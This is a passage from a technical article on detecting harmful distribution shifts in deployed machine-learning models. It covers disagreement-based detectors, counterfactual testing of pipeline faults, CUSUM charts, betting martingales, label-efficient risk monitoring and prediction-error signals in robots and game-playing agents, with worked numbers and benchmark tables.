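To set the threshold, the team draws a batch of m cases from old data that it kept out of training. It measures how often each of the 5,000 variants disagrees with the official predictions and records only the highest rate. It repeats this 1,000 times and, for a false alarm rate α of 10 per cent, sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of the recorded rates. Suppose m is 50 and the threshold is 12 disagreements. After deployment, the monitor runs the same calculation on 50 new unlabelled cases and raises an alarm if any variant disagrees on more than 12 of them.

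Since D3M draws each class at random from the predicted probabilities, the drawn class disagrees with a prediction of probability 0.7 about 30 per cent of the time. Disagreement therefore rises mainly when the model becomes less confident. Like ATC, D3M can miss a shift when the model is confidently wrong about the new cases.

### What the guarantee covers

The proofs cover an idealised two-class D3M that searches all suitable alternatives instead of sampling 5,000. Let f be the deployed model, and let H be the set of models of the same type whose error on the old data stays below a chosen limit. Let ε_P be the highest rate at which any model in H disagrees with f on old data, and let ε_Q be the corresponding rate on new data. The detector tests whether ε_Q exceeds ε_P. The proofs assume that the rule linking inputs to outcomes has not changed, so here too the guarantee does not cover the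 opening example.

If no model in H disagrees with f more on the new data than on the old, the false alarm rate is at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. If ε_Q is greater than ε_P, the chance of an alarm approaches 1 with enough data, and a larger gap takes fewer new cases to detect. The method can fail when f is poorly trained, because models in H may already disagree with it so much on the old data that ε_Q does not exceed ε_P even though the shift is harmful. The chance of detection then stays near the false alarm rate, and collecting more new cases doesn't raise it.

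If f makes more errors on the new data than on the old, at least one model that fits the old data will disagree with f more on the new data, because the true labelling rule is such a model. (The proof assumes that this rule is one of the models under consideration.) But more disagreement doesn't prove that the shift is harmful, since equally good models can also disagree about cases that f classifies correctly.

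According to the paper, a rise in disagreement implies more errors if it is at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is a small error rate and κ is an upper bound on how much the probability of any event differs between the old and new data. Disagreement between two given models is an event, so its probability cannot rise by more than κ, and no real shift can meet the condition. The paper therefore guarantees the low false alarm rate for shifts that do not make it possible for models to disagree more, which is a narrower class than harmless shifts.

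### Benchmarks and hospital records

Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to lower accuracy. They applied a heart-disease model trained on patients in Cleveland and Hungary to patients in Switzerland and California. They ran a photograph classifier on CIFAR-10.1, a second set of test images collected in nearly the same way as the original set. They also ran a cancer detector on tissue slides from a hospital that had supplied none of its training data. The table gives the percentage of batches on which each method raised an alarm. Each batch has 50 cases unless stated otherwise.

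| Method | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output probabilities | 46 | 12 | 87 |
| Domain classifier | 98 | 4 | 59 |
| Detectron | 82 | 83 | 96 |
| D3M | 69 | 74 | 99 |
| D3M with 200 cases | 99 | 99 | 100 |

D3M performed about as well as Detectron on tissue slides and somewhat worse elsewhere, but its checks took much less computation. Its results also varied widely. For heart disease with 50 cases, the standard deviation over ten runs was 33 percentage points. The researchers repeated the experiment until they had ten runs with a false alarm rate below 10 per cent on unchanged data, and counted only those. They also chose D3M's settings partly by how well it detected the shifts being tested, which a team cannot do before it has encountered the shift.

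These benchmarks contain no harmless shifts, so a method that always raised an alarm would score 100 per cent. The hospital data, which cover more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, provide a better test. A model trained on records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days lost little or no performance in the half-years that followed. D3M raised few false alarms over this period, while other methods raised more. In a second test, the model was trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and then tested on groups with growing shares of patients over 85. Its performance dropped clearly, and all the methods detected the change. These results are encouraging, but they include only one harmless shift in one set of records.

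### Fourteen more shifts

An overlapping team ran a broader test on tabular foundation models. These models learn from millions of synthetic tables and can then classify the rows of a real table, given some labelled rows, with no further training. In their November paper, *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) monitored two of these models, TabPFN v2.5 and TabICL v2, using CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement). The paper covers 14 datasets and compares CALD with 15 other detectors.

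CALD briefly retrains the end of the network to give the right answers on a small labelled set of old cases, the anchor, while contradicting its original predictions on the new batch. If the new cases resemble the old, a change that flips the new answers also spoils the old ones, so the loss on the anchor stays high. If the new cases differ from the old, the network can meet both goals, and the loss falls. The monitor raises an alarm when the loss is lower than in about 95 per cent of trial runs on unchanged data.

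The researchers classed a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, which gave seven harmful shifts and seven harmless ones. The table averages the results over each group.

| Detector | Alarm on harmful shifts (%) | No alarm on harmless shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CALD on TabICL | 95 | 57 |
| CALD on TabPFN | 77 | 47 |
| Highest output probability | 95 | 45 |
| GradOrth, a gradient-based score | 76 | 64 |
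| MMD | 94 | 17 |

CALD on TabICL has the best balance, but it raised an alarm in 43 per cent of the tests on harmless shifts and is only modestly better than the model's plain confidence. On a bank's marketing dataset, it almost always raised an alarm. Accuracy there fell by 4.4 points, so the shift only just counts as harmless. On census records, accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, and CALD raised no alarm, while most of the other detectors raised one every time.

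Nguyen and colleagues also prove that no monitor of this type can track harm perfectly. Suppose a model is wrong on every case in one region of the inputs, which holds 10 per cent of cases, and right everywhere else. If half of the other cases move to a different region where the model is right, the inputs have changed greatly but the error rate is still 10 per cent. If instead a tenth of all cases move into the bad region from elsewhere, the error rate doubles. A monitor without labels responds to both shifts because it can't locate the bad region.

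### When the pipeline has changed instead of the population

CALD is not designed to detect label shift, concept shift or engineering errors. Leest and colleagues address engineering errors with counterfactual model testing, published in October 2026. They separate the true features X from the recorded features X* to tell a real fall in music listening, which changes P(X), from a failed join that records zeros, which changes P(X* | X).

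In the recorded data alone, the failed join looks like a concept shift. Suppose 10 per cent of users are truly inactive and 60 per cent of those leave, while only 5 per cent of active users leave. The join then fails for half of all users. Now 55 per cent of users have a recorded zero, and just 15 per cent of those leave. Reweighting old cases to match the new inputs assumes that 60 per cent of users with a recorded zero still leave, which is why it went wrong on the failed join.

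Optimal transport, another standard method, makes the opposite assumption, that only the recording has changed. It pairs each new case with an old one and uses the old case's outcome. Its estimate of the F1 score was off by 0.05 when the join failed and by 0.41 when people really listened less. When both happened together, reweighting was off by 0.11 and optimal transport by 0.36, while an estimate that assumed no change was off by 0.06.

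Counterfactual model testing reproduces both changes on old data with known outcomes. The team uses logs to reproduce the pipeline change. If half the joins now fail, the team picks half of the old rows at random, replaces their listening features with zeros and keeps the outcomes. If activity totals are a week out of date, it replaces each old total with the one from a week earlier. To reproduce the population change, the team reweights the old rows until they match the new ones on variables the fault did not affect, such as the user's country. It then runs the model on the altered rows and compares its predictions with the known outcomes. Repeating the test with one fault removed gives the repair gain, an estimate of how much performance would improve if engineers fixed that fault.

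The method assumes that the faults show up in the logs and that users with the same unaffected attributes have the same true behaviour and outcomes as before. The second assumption fails in the opening example.

The researchers injected six kinds of fault into 12 benchmark datasets and three datasets ordered by date, which covered subscriber churn, trip durations and loan defaults. The faults included missing fields, failed joins, outdated totals and changed conversions of units or categories. The table gives the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, for faults that caused missing data.

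| Estimate | 12 benchmark datasets | Churn | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Reweighting on recorded inputs | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Optimal transport | 5.8 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| Both changes reproduced | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Reproducing both changes was also best in most of the other comparisons, but assuming no change was better for the F1 score on loan defaults with missing data. In these tests, the method had correct information about every fault. When the researchers injected four faults at once and hid some of them, the errors grew with each fault they hid. Real incidents may involve longer chains of processing steps than the simulated ones, and the researchers have not yet tried the method on a live system.

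The churn case follows one model for 12 weeks with five injected faults, while the true outcomes arrive 37 days late. In week 6, the join that supplies user profiles failed for many users, but repairing it would have gained little. The most valuable repair was to a changed table of payment types, which might look minor on a dashboard. In week 9, correcting a change in monetary units offered by far the largest gain. The method identified this repair, but a test that ignored the change in population rated it as slightly harmful. By week 12, repairing the outdated activity totals would have lowered the F1 score.

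In week 8, the share of subscribers who left nearly doubled and the model's performance fell sharply, but the estimate did not show the fall. The injected faults did not cause the fall, since it also appears in the data without them. The researchers did not establish the cause, but a change in why people leave would have this effect. A real operator would not have learned of the fall for more than five weeks.

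### Two views of harmless shifts

The D3M paper counts an alarm on a harmless shift as a mistake, because it interrupts the service needlessly and adds to the alarms that staff learn to ignore. For example, if a hospital's patients change slowly over four years but its model stays accurate, an alarm every six months is of little use. Leest and colleagues say that the drift measures teams usually watch are only weakly related to losses in performance.

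Others hold that a model should be rechecked after a shift even if its accuracy has not yet fallen. Ginsberg and colleagues define a harmful shift as one that "may weaken" a model's ability to generalise. Under that definition, the harm begins when the old test results stop being evidence about the new cases. The hospital data partly support this view, because performance fell further as the share of patients over 85 grew. An alarm at the first small increase would have come before most of the damage. The line between harmless and harmful is also partly arbitrary, as in the bank's case, where the loss of 4.4 points was just under the limit of 4.8.

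The disagreement is partly about how much labelling a fresh check requires, and it can require little. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) simulates a monitor that requests true labels, and requests more of them when the inputs shift. After a harmless shift, the basic version kept checking almost every case, because the inputs never returned to their old distribution. An improved version adopts the new data as its reference once the labels confirm that the risk is acceptable. After the shift, it checked about 2 per cent of cases over the whole period and less than 1 per cent towards the end. In the harmful shifts tested, it raised alarms at the same times as the basic version. For a team that can obtain labels quickly, checking once per shift seems better than ignoring harmless shifts or raising repeated alarms about them.

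A trigger that depends on the inputs would still never fire in the opening example, so the team also has to collect some labels at regular intervals, whether or not the trigger fires. Twenty labels are enough to detect a fall in accuracy from 95 to 55 per cent. If the team raises an alarm when at least five of the 20 predictions are wrong, it will do so 0.3 per cent of the time before the fall and 98 per cent of the time after it.

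## Raising an alarm over time without constant false alarms

The check with 20 labels has a false alarm rate of 0.3 per cent, so a team that repeats it every day can expect about one false alarm a year. An hourly test at the usual 5 per cent level raises about 438 false alarms a year (8,760 × 0.05), even if nothing changes. The same calculation applies to a team that sends the same probe to a hosted model every hour.

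Repeated testing also causes false alarms when each new case is added to one growing sample instead of being tested in separate windows. Each test is another chance to be wrong, so a team that tests at a fixed level after every case and never stops will eventually get a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this with an ordinary lower confidence bound on an average. The bound kept to its 10 per cent error rate when they checked it once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they checked it repeatedly as the sample grew to 1,000, the error rate soon passed 10 per cent.

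The team could use the Bonferroni correction to keep the chance of any false alarm during the year below 5 per cent, raising an alarm only when a test's p-value is below 0.0000057. A small but lasting change might then never raise an alarm, because each hour's data would have to provide very strong evidence on its own. Sequential methods instead carry evidence over from one hour to the next.

### The CUSUM chart

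The statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, in 1954 for industrial quality control. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of some measurement while the system works normally, and let y_i = (x_i − μ)/σ be the i-th reading in standard units. The chart starts at C_0 = 0 and follows

C_i = max(0, C_{i−1} + y_i − k)

It raises an alarm when C_i exceeds a threshold h. The constant k, called the reference value (unrelated to the reference sample), pulls the sum back towards zero while the system is normal. After the mean rises by δ standard deviations, the sum grows by about δ − k per reading. A second sum, with −y_i in place of y_i, detects falls in the mean.

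The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through an example with μ = 50, σ = 5, k = 0.5 and h = 5. The mean rises to about 56.5 after the seventh reading.

| Reading | x | y | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The alarm comes at reading 12, the fifth after the change. All five readings are less than two standard deviations above 50, so a chart that judges each reading separately, with the usual limit of three standard deviations, would raise no alarm.

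The usual choice for detecting a shift of size δ is k = δ/2. According to *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture by Bourazas (2026), this gives the shortest average delay for that shift among all charts with the same average time to a false alarm. The threshold h then sets the balance between false alarms and delay. The table gives average numbers of readings for k = 0.5. The CUSUM figures come from SAS, a statistics software company, and the figures for single readings come from the textbook chapter.

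| Rule | To a false alarm | Delay, shift of 0.5σ | Delay, 1σ | Delay, 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, h = 3 | 59 | 17 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 168 | 27 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| CUSUM, h = 5 | 465 | 38 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| CUSUM, h = 6 | 1,277 | 51 | 12.4 | 4.7 |
| Single readings, 3σ limit | 370 | 155 | 44 | 6.3 |

Raising h by one cuts false alarms to just over a third but delays detection of a 1σ shift by only two readings. With hourly readings and h = 5, a team gets about 19 false alarms a year instead of 438. With h = 6, it gets about seven. The single-reading rule detects very large shifts faster, taking 1.2 readings instead of 2.0 for a 4σ shift, so factories often run both.

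These figures assume independent, normally distributed readings with a known mean and standard deviation. An hourly error rate that rises every night violates these assumptions, so the chart will raise more false alarms than the table shows.

### Betting that something has changed

A different approach, which doesn't require a normal distribution, is modelled on a gambler who starts with one euro and bets, at fair odds, that the data have changed. If nothing has changed, the gambler's expected capital after each bet equals the capital before it, which makes the capital a martingale. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the probability of such capital ever reaching c euros is at most 1/c. A team that raises an alarm when the capital reaches 100 euros therefore has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often it checks the data.

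Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, construct the fair bets from ranks. They give each case a score for how unusual it is, such as the model's prediction error, and compute a p-value from its rank among all the scores so far. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Multiplying the capital by 1.5 − p is then a fair bet, because the factor averages one. A p-value of 0.9 reduces one euro to 0.60, and a p-value of 0.1 raises it to 1.40. If a change kept producing p-values of 0.1, one euro would grow to more than 100 after 14 cases. The researchers also divide the capital among this bet, the opposite bet and not betting, because a change can push the scores either way.

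In one experiment, models trained to rate white wines were then tested on reds. With a threshold of 100, the martingale based on a neural network's errors took a median of 55 red wines to raise an alarm. A martingale that measured only how far each wine's chemistry lay from the training data, without using the ratings, took 29, but it also reacts to harmless shifts. In *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, the average inputs to an income model trained on Californians shift similarly in Washington, DC, and in South Dakota, but the model's error falls from 17.1 to 14.9 per cent in DC and rises to 27.8 per cent in South Dakota.

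The gambler's capital tends to shrink while nothing changes. In simulations of a million unchanged cases, Vovk and colleagues found a median final capital of 10⁻¹⁷²⁰ euros. Winning back enough to signal a late change would then take very long, so they apply CUSUM to the capital. If S_n is the capital after n cases, the monitor tracks the largest value of S_n/S_i over all earlier cases i, as if the gambler had started afresh at the best possible moment. The related Shiryaev-Roberts rule adds up these ratios instead.

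Both rules have a weaker guarantee, that the average time to a false alarm is at least c cases. Many false alarms can still come early. With c set to one million, a quarter of the simulated false alarms from the Shiryaev-Roberts rule came before case 320,000. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* describes a more extreme example, a useless rule that still meets the guarantee. It raises an alarm immediately with a probability of 99 per cent and otherwise waits a hundred times the required average.

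### Monitoring the error rate itself

Podkopaev and Ramdas wanted an alarm only for harmful shifts, so they monitor the model's loss directly. From labelled old cases, the monitor calculates an upper bound U on the old error rate. As labels arrive for new cases, it calculates a lower bound L_t on the average error rate since monitoring began. The lower bounds form a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once with a stated probability, however many cases have arrived. The monitor raises an alarm when

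L_t > U + ε

where ε is the rise in error that the team will tolerate. If the average error rate never rises by more than ε, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, the sum of the error probabilities of the two bounds. The proof requires independent cases and a loss with a fixed maximum, and the labelled cases have to represent the rest. It allows the new data to keep changing in any way. Labels may arrive late, but then so does the alarm.

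This generality makes the monitor less sensitive. In the researchers' simulation with 1,000 old cases, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. So with a tolerance of five points, a model with a measured error of 10 per cent would trigger an alarm only once L_t passed 17.5 per cent. Of the distortions tested on handwritten digits with a tolerance of ten points, only moving the digits within the image did consistent harm, although it looks the mildest to a person.

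An average taken since the start also responds slowly to a late failure. Suppose the error rate is 5 per cent for 10,000 cases and then jumps to 25 per cent. The running average needs another 3,333 cases to reach 10 per cent, and the alarm comes even later. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas propose starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. The guarantee then becomes that a false alarm takes at least 1/δ cases on average, and the computation grows with the square of the number of cases.

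Labelling only some of the cases adds a further delay. If a team labels one case in 100, a change that comes just after a labelled case goes unseen for another 99. Let b be the share of cases labelled while all is well, τ the tolerated error rate and r the new one, and let the chance of a false alarm within the first m cases be at most m/A. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* proves that if earlier labels alone determine when to request the next one, the worst-case average delay is at least roughly

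ln A / D + 1/b, where D = r ln(r/τ) + (1 − r) ln((1 − r)/(1 − τ))

For τ = 10 per cent and r = 20 per cent, D is 0.044. With A = 100,000 and b = 1 per cent, the minimum is about 260 + 100 = 360 cases. Nobody has yet shown that a rule can reach this minimum, and getting close would require labelling nearly every case once the errors start to look suspicious. A team that kept labelling one case in 100 would need 26,000 cases to collect 260 labels.

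Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, adapted the betting method to avoid alarms over harmless changes. When a martingale on the inputs detects a covariate shift, the method reweights the old cases to resemble the new ones. A second martingale tracks how new prediction errors rank against those of the reweighted cases. On data from a survey of medical spending, an ordinary martingale raised an alarm after a harmless shift and the reweighted one did not. An alarm from the error martingale alone suggests a concept shift, while alarms from both suggest a covariate shift too large for reweighting to correct. The guarantee on false alarms holds only if the estimated weights are correct, so an alarm can also mean that the weights are wrong.

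The researchers then injected concept shifts and compared detection delays with those of Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitors. The table gives the average number of cases before an alarm. In the middle columns, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is 1 per cent. In the last two, the average number of cases before a false alarm is 20,000.

| Data | Betting, 1% ever | Risk monitor, 1% ever | Betting, average | Risk monitor, average |
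|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under the strict guarantee, betting was three to five times faster than the risk monitor. Under the looser guarantee, the two were about equal on the bicycle hire data and fairly close on the medical spending data. The comparison somewhat favours betting, because it only has to detect that the errors have changed, while the risk monitor has to detect that they have got worse.

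### Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring

All these error monitors need true labels, which are scarce. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (February 2026), Zhang, Cai and colleagues introduced a method that needs fewer of them. A second model predicts the right answer for each unlabelled case, and the monitor uses these predictions as synthetic labels. It then uses a few true labels to correct the resulting bias.

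Suppose a language model answers customers' questions. On 1,000 unchecked answers, the synthetic labels imply an error rate of 12 per cent. On another 100 answers that people have also checked, the synthetic labels imply 10 errors and the people find 15. The synthetic labels therefore understate the error rate by about five points, and the corrected estimate is 12 + (15 − 10) = 17 per cent. In general,

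estimate = η × (synthetic error, unlabelled cases) + (true error, labelled cases) − η × (synthetic error, labelled cases)

The weight η sets how much the monitor relies on synthetic labels, and setting η = 0 gives the labels-only monitor. The two synthetic terms cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if the second model is poor. The monitor builds a confidence sequence from this estimate and raises an alarm by the same rule as Podkopaev and Ramdas, with the same kind of guarantee.

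Zhang and colleagues call the guarantee assumption-free, meaning it assumes nothing about the second model or the form of the shift. It still requires a bounded loss, independent cases, and labelled cases drawn at random from the same current data as the unlabelled ones. A shop that gets true labels only for payments that customers dispute does not meet the last requirement, because those payments are not a random sample.

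Synthetic labels reduce random error in the estimate if they track the true errors closely. But they also widen the estimate's possible range from [0, 1] to [−η, 1 + η], and the bounds have to account for this. With a weak second model and a large η, the monitor can be slower to raise an alarm than one that uses only true labels. The method therefore adjusts η over time, using only past data.

Each step of the experiments supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases. In one experiment, photographs became gradually noisier, and the classifier's running error crossed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only monitor at about step 800, while a monitor without labels raised none in that period. In another experiment, Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model from 2024, answered questions that became harder from step 200. Its running error crossed the limit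 at step 280, and the new monitor raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only monitor at about step 530. The alarm came earlier with better synthetic labels, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 as the second model and an adjusted η, compared with step 509 with the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

In a test on unchanged questions, the false alarm rate stayed below its 15 per cent target at every step. The experiments on delay allowed a generous 25 per cent chance of ever raising a false alarm, and a lower one would lengthen the delays. Even with this allowance, every reported alarm came more than 150 steps after the error had crossed its limit. A monitor that waits for proof of errors can shorten the detection delay, but it will normally still raise the alarm after the error has crossed its limit.

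### Gradual drift and moving references

Slow changes are hard for all these methods to detect. In work on predicting radio interference, *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) reports that its detector found an abrupt step within a few hundred samples. A gradual ramp took about ten times as long to detect, and in about a quarter of runs the detector missed some slow changes in network load.

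For detecting slow drift, the choice of reference matters most. Suppose a daily reading rises by 0.003 standard deviations a day, and a team compares the mean of the last 30 days with that of the 30 days before. The two means differ by only 0.09 standard deviations, however long the drift goes on, because the reference drifts too. A test at the 5 per cent level then raises an alarm about 6 per cent of the time. The means of the first and last 30 days of the year differ by one standard deviation, and the same test detects that difference 97 per cent of the time. A CUSUM chart with a fixed mean and k = 0.5 will also detect the drift eventually, but the average reading takes 167 days just to exceed k.

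A reference set that grows can be contaminated in the same way. Vovk and colleagues rank each case among all the cases so far. In one run on the wine data, the capital stopped growing after about 900 reds, because the reference set then held so many reds that new ones no longer looked unusual.

A fixed reference has the opposite fault, because harmless ageing of the equipment builds up until it looks like a change. *Q-TRACE* (2026), which looks for attacks on equipment that exchanges encryption keys by light, therefore uses both kinds of reference. A moving reference of the 48 preceding windows cancels slow drift and shows abrupt changes clearly. A slower attack can evade the moving reference, but comparison with data from the equipment's installation will eventually reveal it. The online shop also needs both, because its supplier switches to cents one batch of banks at a time, and a moving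 reference would soon contain many payments in cents.

### After the alarm

A statistical alarm doesn't determine what to do about it. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) presents a software library that includes betting martingales and deliberately keeps decisions such as retraining out of the alarm code.

Engineers should check the monitor first because doing so takes little effort. They can rerun the stored reference cases through the live pipeline. If the results differ from the stored ones, the cause is in the software or the monitor rather than a change in the customers. Engineers should also check whether the reference covers the current season and whether someone has recently changed the monitor's code.

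The next step after an alarm is to label a random sample of new cases. The sample excludes the cases that set off the alarm, because alarms tend to come when errors are high partly by chance. With 100 labelled cases, a rule that requires at least ten errors confirms a rise in the error rate from 5 to 15 per cent about 94 per cent of the time. If the rate is still 5 per cent, the same rule wrongly confirms a rise about 3 per cent of the time.

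If the harm is real and began with an update, rolling back the update is usually the fastest repair. A change in customers' behaviour may require retraining instead, but a model retrained on a broken data feed learns the fault and fails again when someone repairs the feed. Vovk and colleagues suggest choosing the training data by running a martingale backwards from the latest cases until it detects a change, then using only the cases since that change. For teams that have to plan retraining in advance, they propose setting a date and bringing it forward only on strong evidence, with at most a 3 per cent chance of doing so needlessly.

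A shift may need a response while an agent is still working on a task. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) checks a betting-style alarm after each retrieval or tool call. An alarm can stop the agent, send the case to a person, or make the agent retrieve its information again before it gives a final answer.

After a repair, the team restarts the monitor, with a new reference sample if normal conditions have changed. A CUSUM chart can restart at h/2 instead of zero so that it detects a failed repair sooner. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, this cuts the average delay in detecting a remaining 1σ shift from 10.4 readings to 6.4. It also shortens the average time to a false alarm, but only from 465 readings to 430.

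## Prediction errors and other internal signals that can move before actions do

Robots, game players and controllers don't have to wait for true labels, because their own sensors record the result of each action a moment later. If a program predicts that result, the next sensor reading serves as the label, so no one has to supply one. These predictions can start to go wrong while the system is still doing its job well.

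### Why the score can hold for a while

Many systems have spare capacity, so their performance can hold steady after conditions change. A delivery cart that uses half its motor power can overcome a lot of extra friction before it runs late. Feedback also hides the problem, because a controller that measures the cart's speed adds power whenever the cart is slow. In games and many robot tasks, the reward comes only after a long series of actions. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) rejected rewards as a warning signal for this reason in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*. They add that even frequent rewards have to decline for some time before the fall is clear.

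An average score can also stay the same because gains offset losses. *RoboDyna* (2026) compares 700 matched pairs of robot runs, with and without a delay between seeing and acting. For the robot model π0.5, the outcome changed in 85 pairs, with some runs succeeding only without the delay and others only with it.

### Surprise at each step

To monitor prediction errors, a team records the system under normal conditions and trains a model on the records. Given the current state s and the action a, the model gives a probability for every possible next state s′. In service, the monitor calculates the surprise at each step, −ln p(s′ | s, a), and compares a running average with its normal range. If the model predicts a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

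surprise = ½((s′ − μ)/σ)² + ln(σ√(2π))

Suppose a warehouse cart must gain 20 cm/s in each step as it pulls away. On a normal floor, each per cent of motor power adds 0.4 cm/s, so at 50 per cent power the model predicts a gain of 20 cm/s, with a standard deviation of 2 cm/s. The average surprise is 2.1. From day 2, friction rises daily, and the controller adds power to compensate.

| Day | Motor power (%) | Predicted gain (cm/s) | Actual gain (cm/s) | Average surprise | Late deliveries (%) |
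|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 60 | 24 | 20 | 4.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 80 | 32 | 20 | 20.1 | 1 |
| 4 | 100 | 40 | 20 | 52.1 | 1 |
| 5 | 100 | 40 | 16 | 74.1 | 30 |

If the monitor averages the last 20 steps and raises an alarm above 2.6, a given average will exceed the limit by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. On day 2 the average passes 2.6 after about five steps. A monitor that tracked only speed would detect nothing before day 5, so the lead time is three days.

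### Detecting changed dynamics

In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared 15 detectors on six simulated systems, including a moon lander, three walking or running robots and the game Breakout. They trained ten policies (programs that choose the actions) for each system and introduced a fault a third of the way through each run. The main comparison covers sensor noise, sensor dropout, an abrupt shift in all readings and a stuck actuator. The last column of the table covers a different fault on the lander, which made every movement larger than the policy specified.

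| Signal | AUROC, four faults | Delay (steps) | AUROC, changed movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise minus the surprise of a backward prediction | 0.958 | 11.1 | 0.805 |
| Smallest error among sampled predictions | 0.917 | 12.5 | 0.790 |
| One model's prediction error | 0.911 | 11.8 | 0.686 |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 0.864 | 27.1 | 0.536 |
| Distance of readings from usual values | 0.827 | 53.1 | 0.545 |

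The researchers designed the top method, but its backward prediction added nothing. Surprise alone gave about the same AUROC and raised the alarm two steps sooner, so they recommend the simpler version. Both versions subtract the normal value for that point in the run, divide by its usual spread and average over 20 steps.

An ensemble is a group of models trained on different random resamples of the same records. Its disagreement score measures how much their predictions vary, without comparing them with what happened. On day 2 in the warehouse, every member would predict a gain of about 24, so disagreement would stay low. It would rise only if the cart reached power levels that were rare in the records. This probably explains why disagreement was close to chance when the lander's movements changed. Ensembles did best in an earlier comparison, *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection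 in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021), but it covered only three uncertainty methods.

Nearly every detector in the table used a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of normal steps, so even a detector that had learned nothing would raise an alarm within about 20 steps on average if its scores were independent. An operator would need one of the stricter alarm rules for repeated testing, which would make the delays longer than those in the table.

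A detector can also seem to detect a fault when it is only responding to an ordinary change during a run, such as the move from cruising to landing, which is harder to predict. Eight of the 15 detectors distinguished the early part of a normal run from the later part. In the team's July benchmark, *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), one detector scored an AUROC of 0.90 when the researchers compared readings before and after the fault, but 0.54 when they compared the same moments in faulty and normal runs.

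Zollicoffer and colleagues measured surprise in a world model, a network that predicts what the system will see next. Surprise here is how far a new image changes the model's estimate of the current state. Their monitor raises an alarm when this change exceeds the amount the image would contribute if the model had no memory of earlier steps, so nobody has to tune a threshold. They trained agents on normal Atari games, then altered the games and recorded 300 runs of each version. The monitor detected invisible cars in Freeway immediately and altered gravity in Seaquest after 46 steps on average.

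*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) introduced a method that feeds an ensemble's prediction errors into CUSUM charts. The newer monitor had false alarm rates of at most 1 per cent, compared with 17 to 43 per cent on Atari for the earlier method. The newer monitor was much weaker at detecting some physical changes. Its AUROC was 0.51, about the same as guessing, when the researchers altered the damping of a simulated four-legged robot.

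### Detection, diagnosis and adjustment

Researchers who study open-world novelty, meaning changes that a system's builders did not anticipate, treat detecting, diagnosing and adjusting to a change as separate problems. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) credits Langley (2020) with a framework for describing the surroundings of goal-directed physical agents and how those surroundings can change. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) cites Langley and a 2024 *Nature Machine Intelligence* article by Kejriwal and colleagues for the requirement that an agent identify the relevant change, revise its strategy and keep pursuing its original goal.

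The US defence research agency DARPA funded much of this work through a programme called SAIL-ON. The programme defined novelty as a violation of the assumptions in an agent's model of the world, according to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023). Some teams built altered environments, and others built agents to detect, characterise and accommodate the changes. In the scoring in *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), an agent gets half a point if it detects the change but understands only enough to abort its mission, and a full point if it detects the change and completes the mission.

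*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes a SAIL-ON agent that played Monopoly under hidden rule changes. The agent kept a running estimate of how often each die showed each number and used these estimates to value its moves. The method in effect adds imaginary earlier rolls to the real ones. If the agent starts with ten imaginary rolls of each number and then sees 20 sixes in 60 real rolls, its estimate for a six rises from 16.7 per cent to 30/120, or 25 per cent. The agent uses the estimate to identify what has changed and adjusts by revaluing its moves.

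Average surprise would miss this change. A model of a fair die gives every number a probability of 1/6, so the surprise of each roll is always ln 6, or about 1.79, even if the die is loaded. Counting how often each number comes up works because a fair die produces 20 or more sixes in only about one in 800 sets of 60 rolls.

### Randomness, unfamiliar places and predictors that adapt

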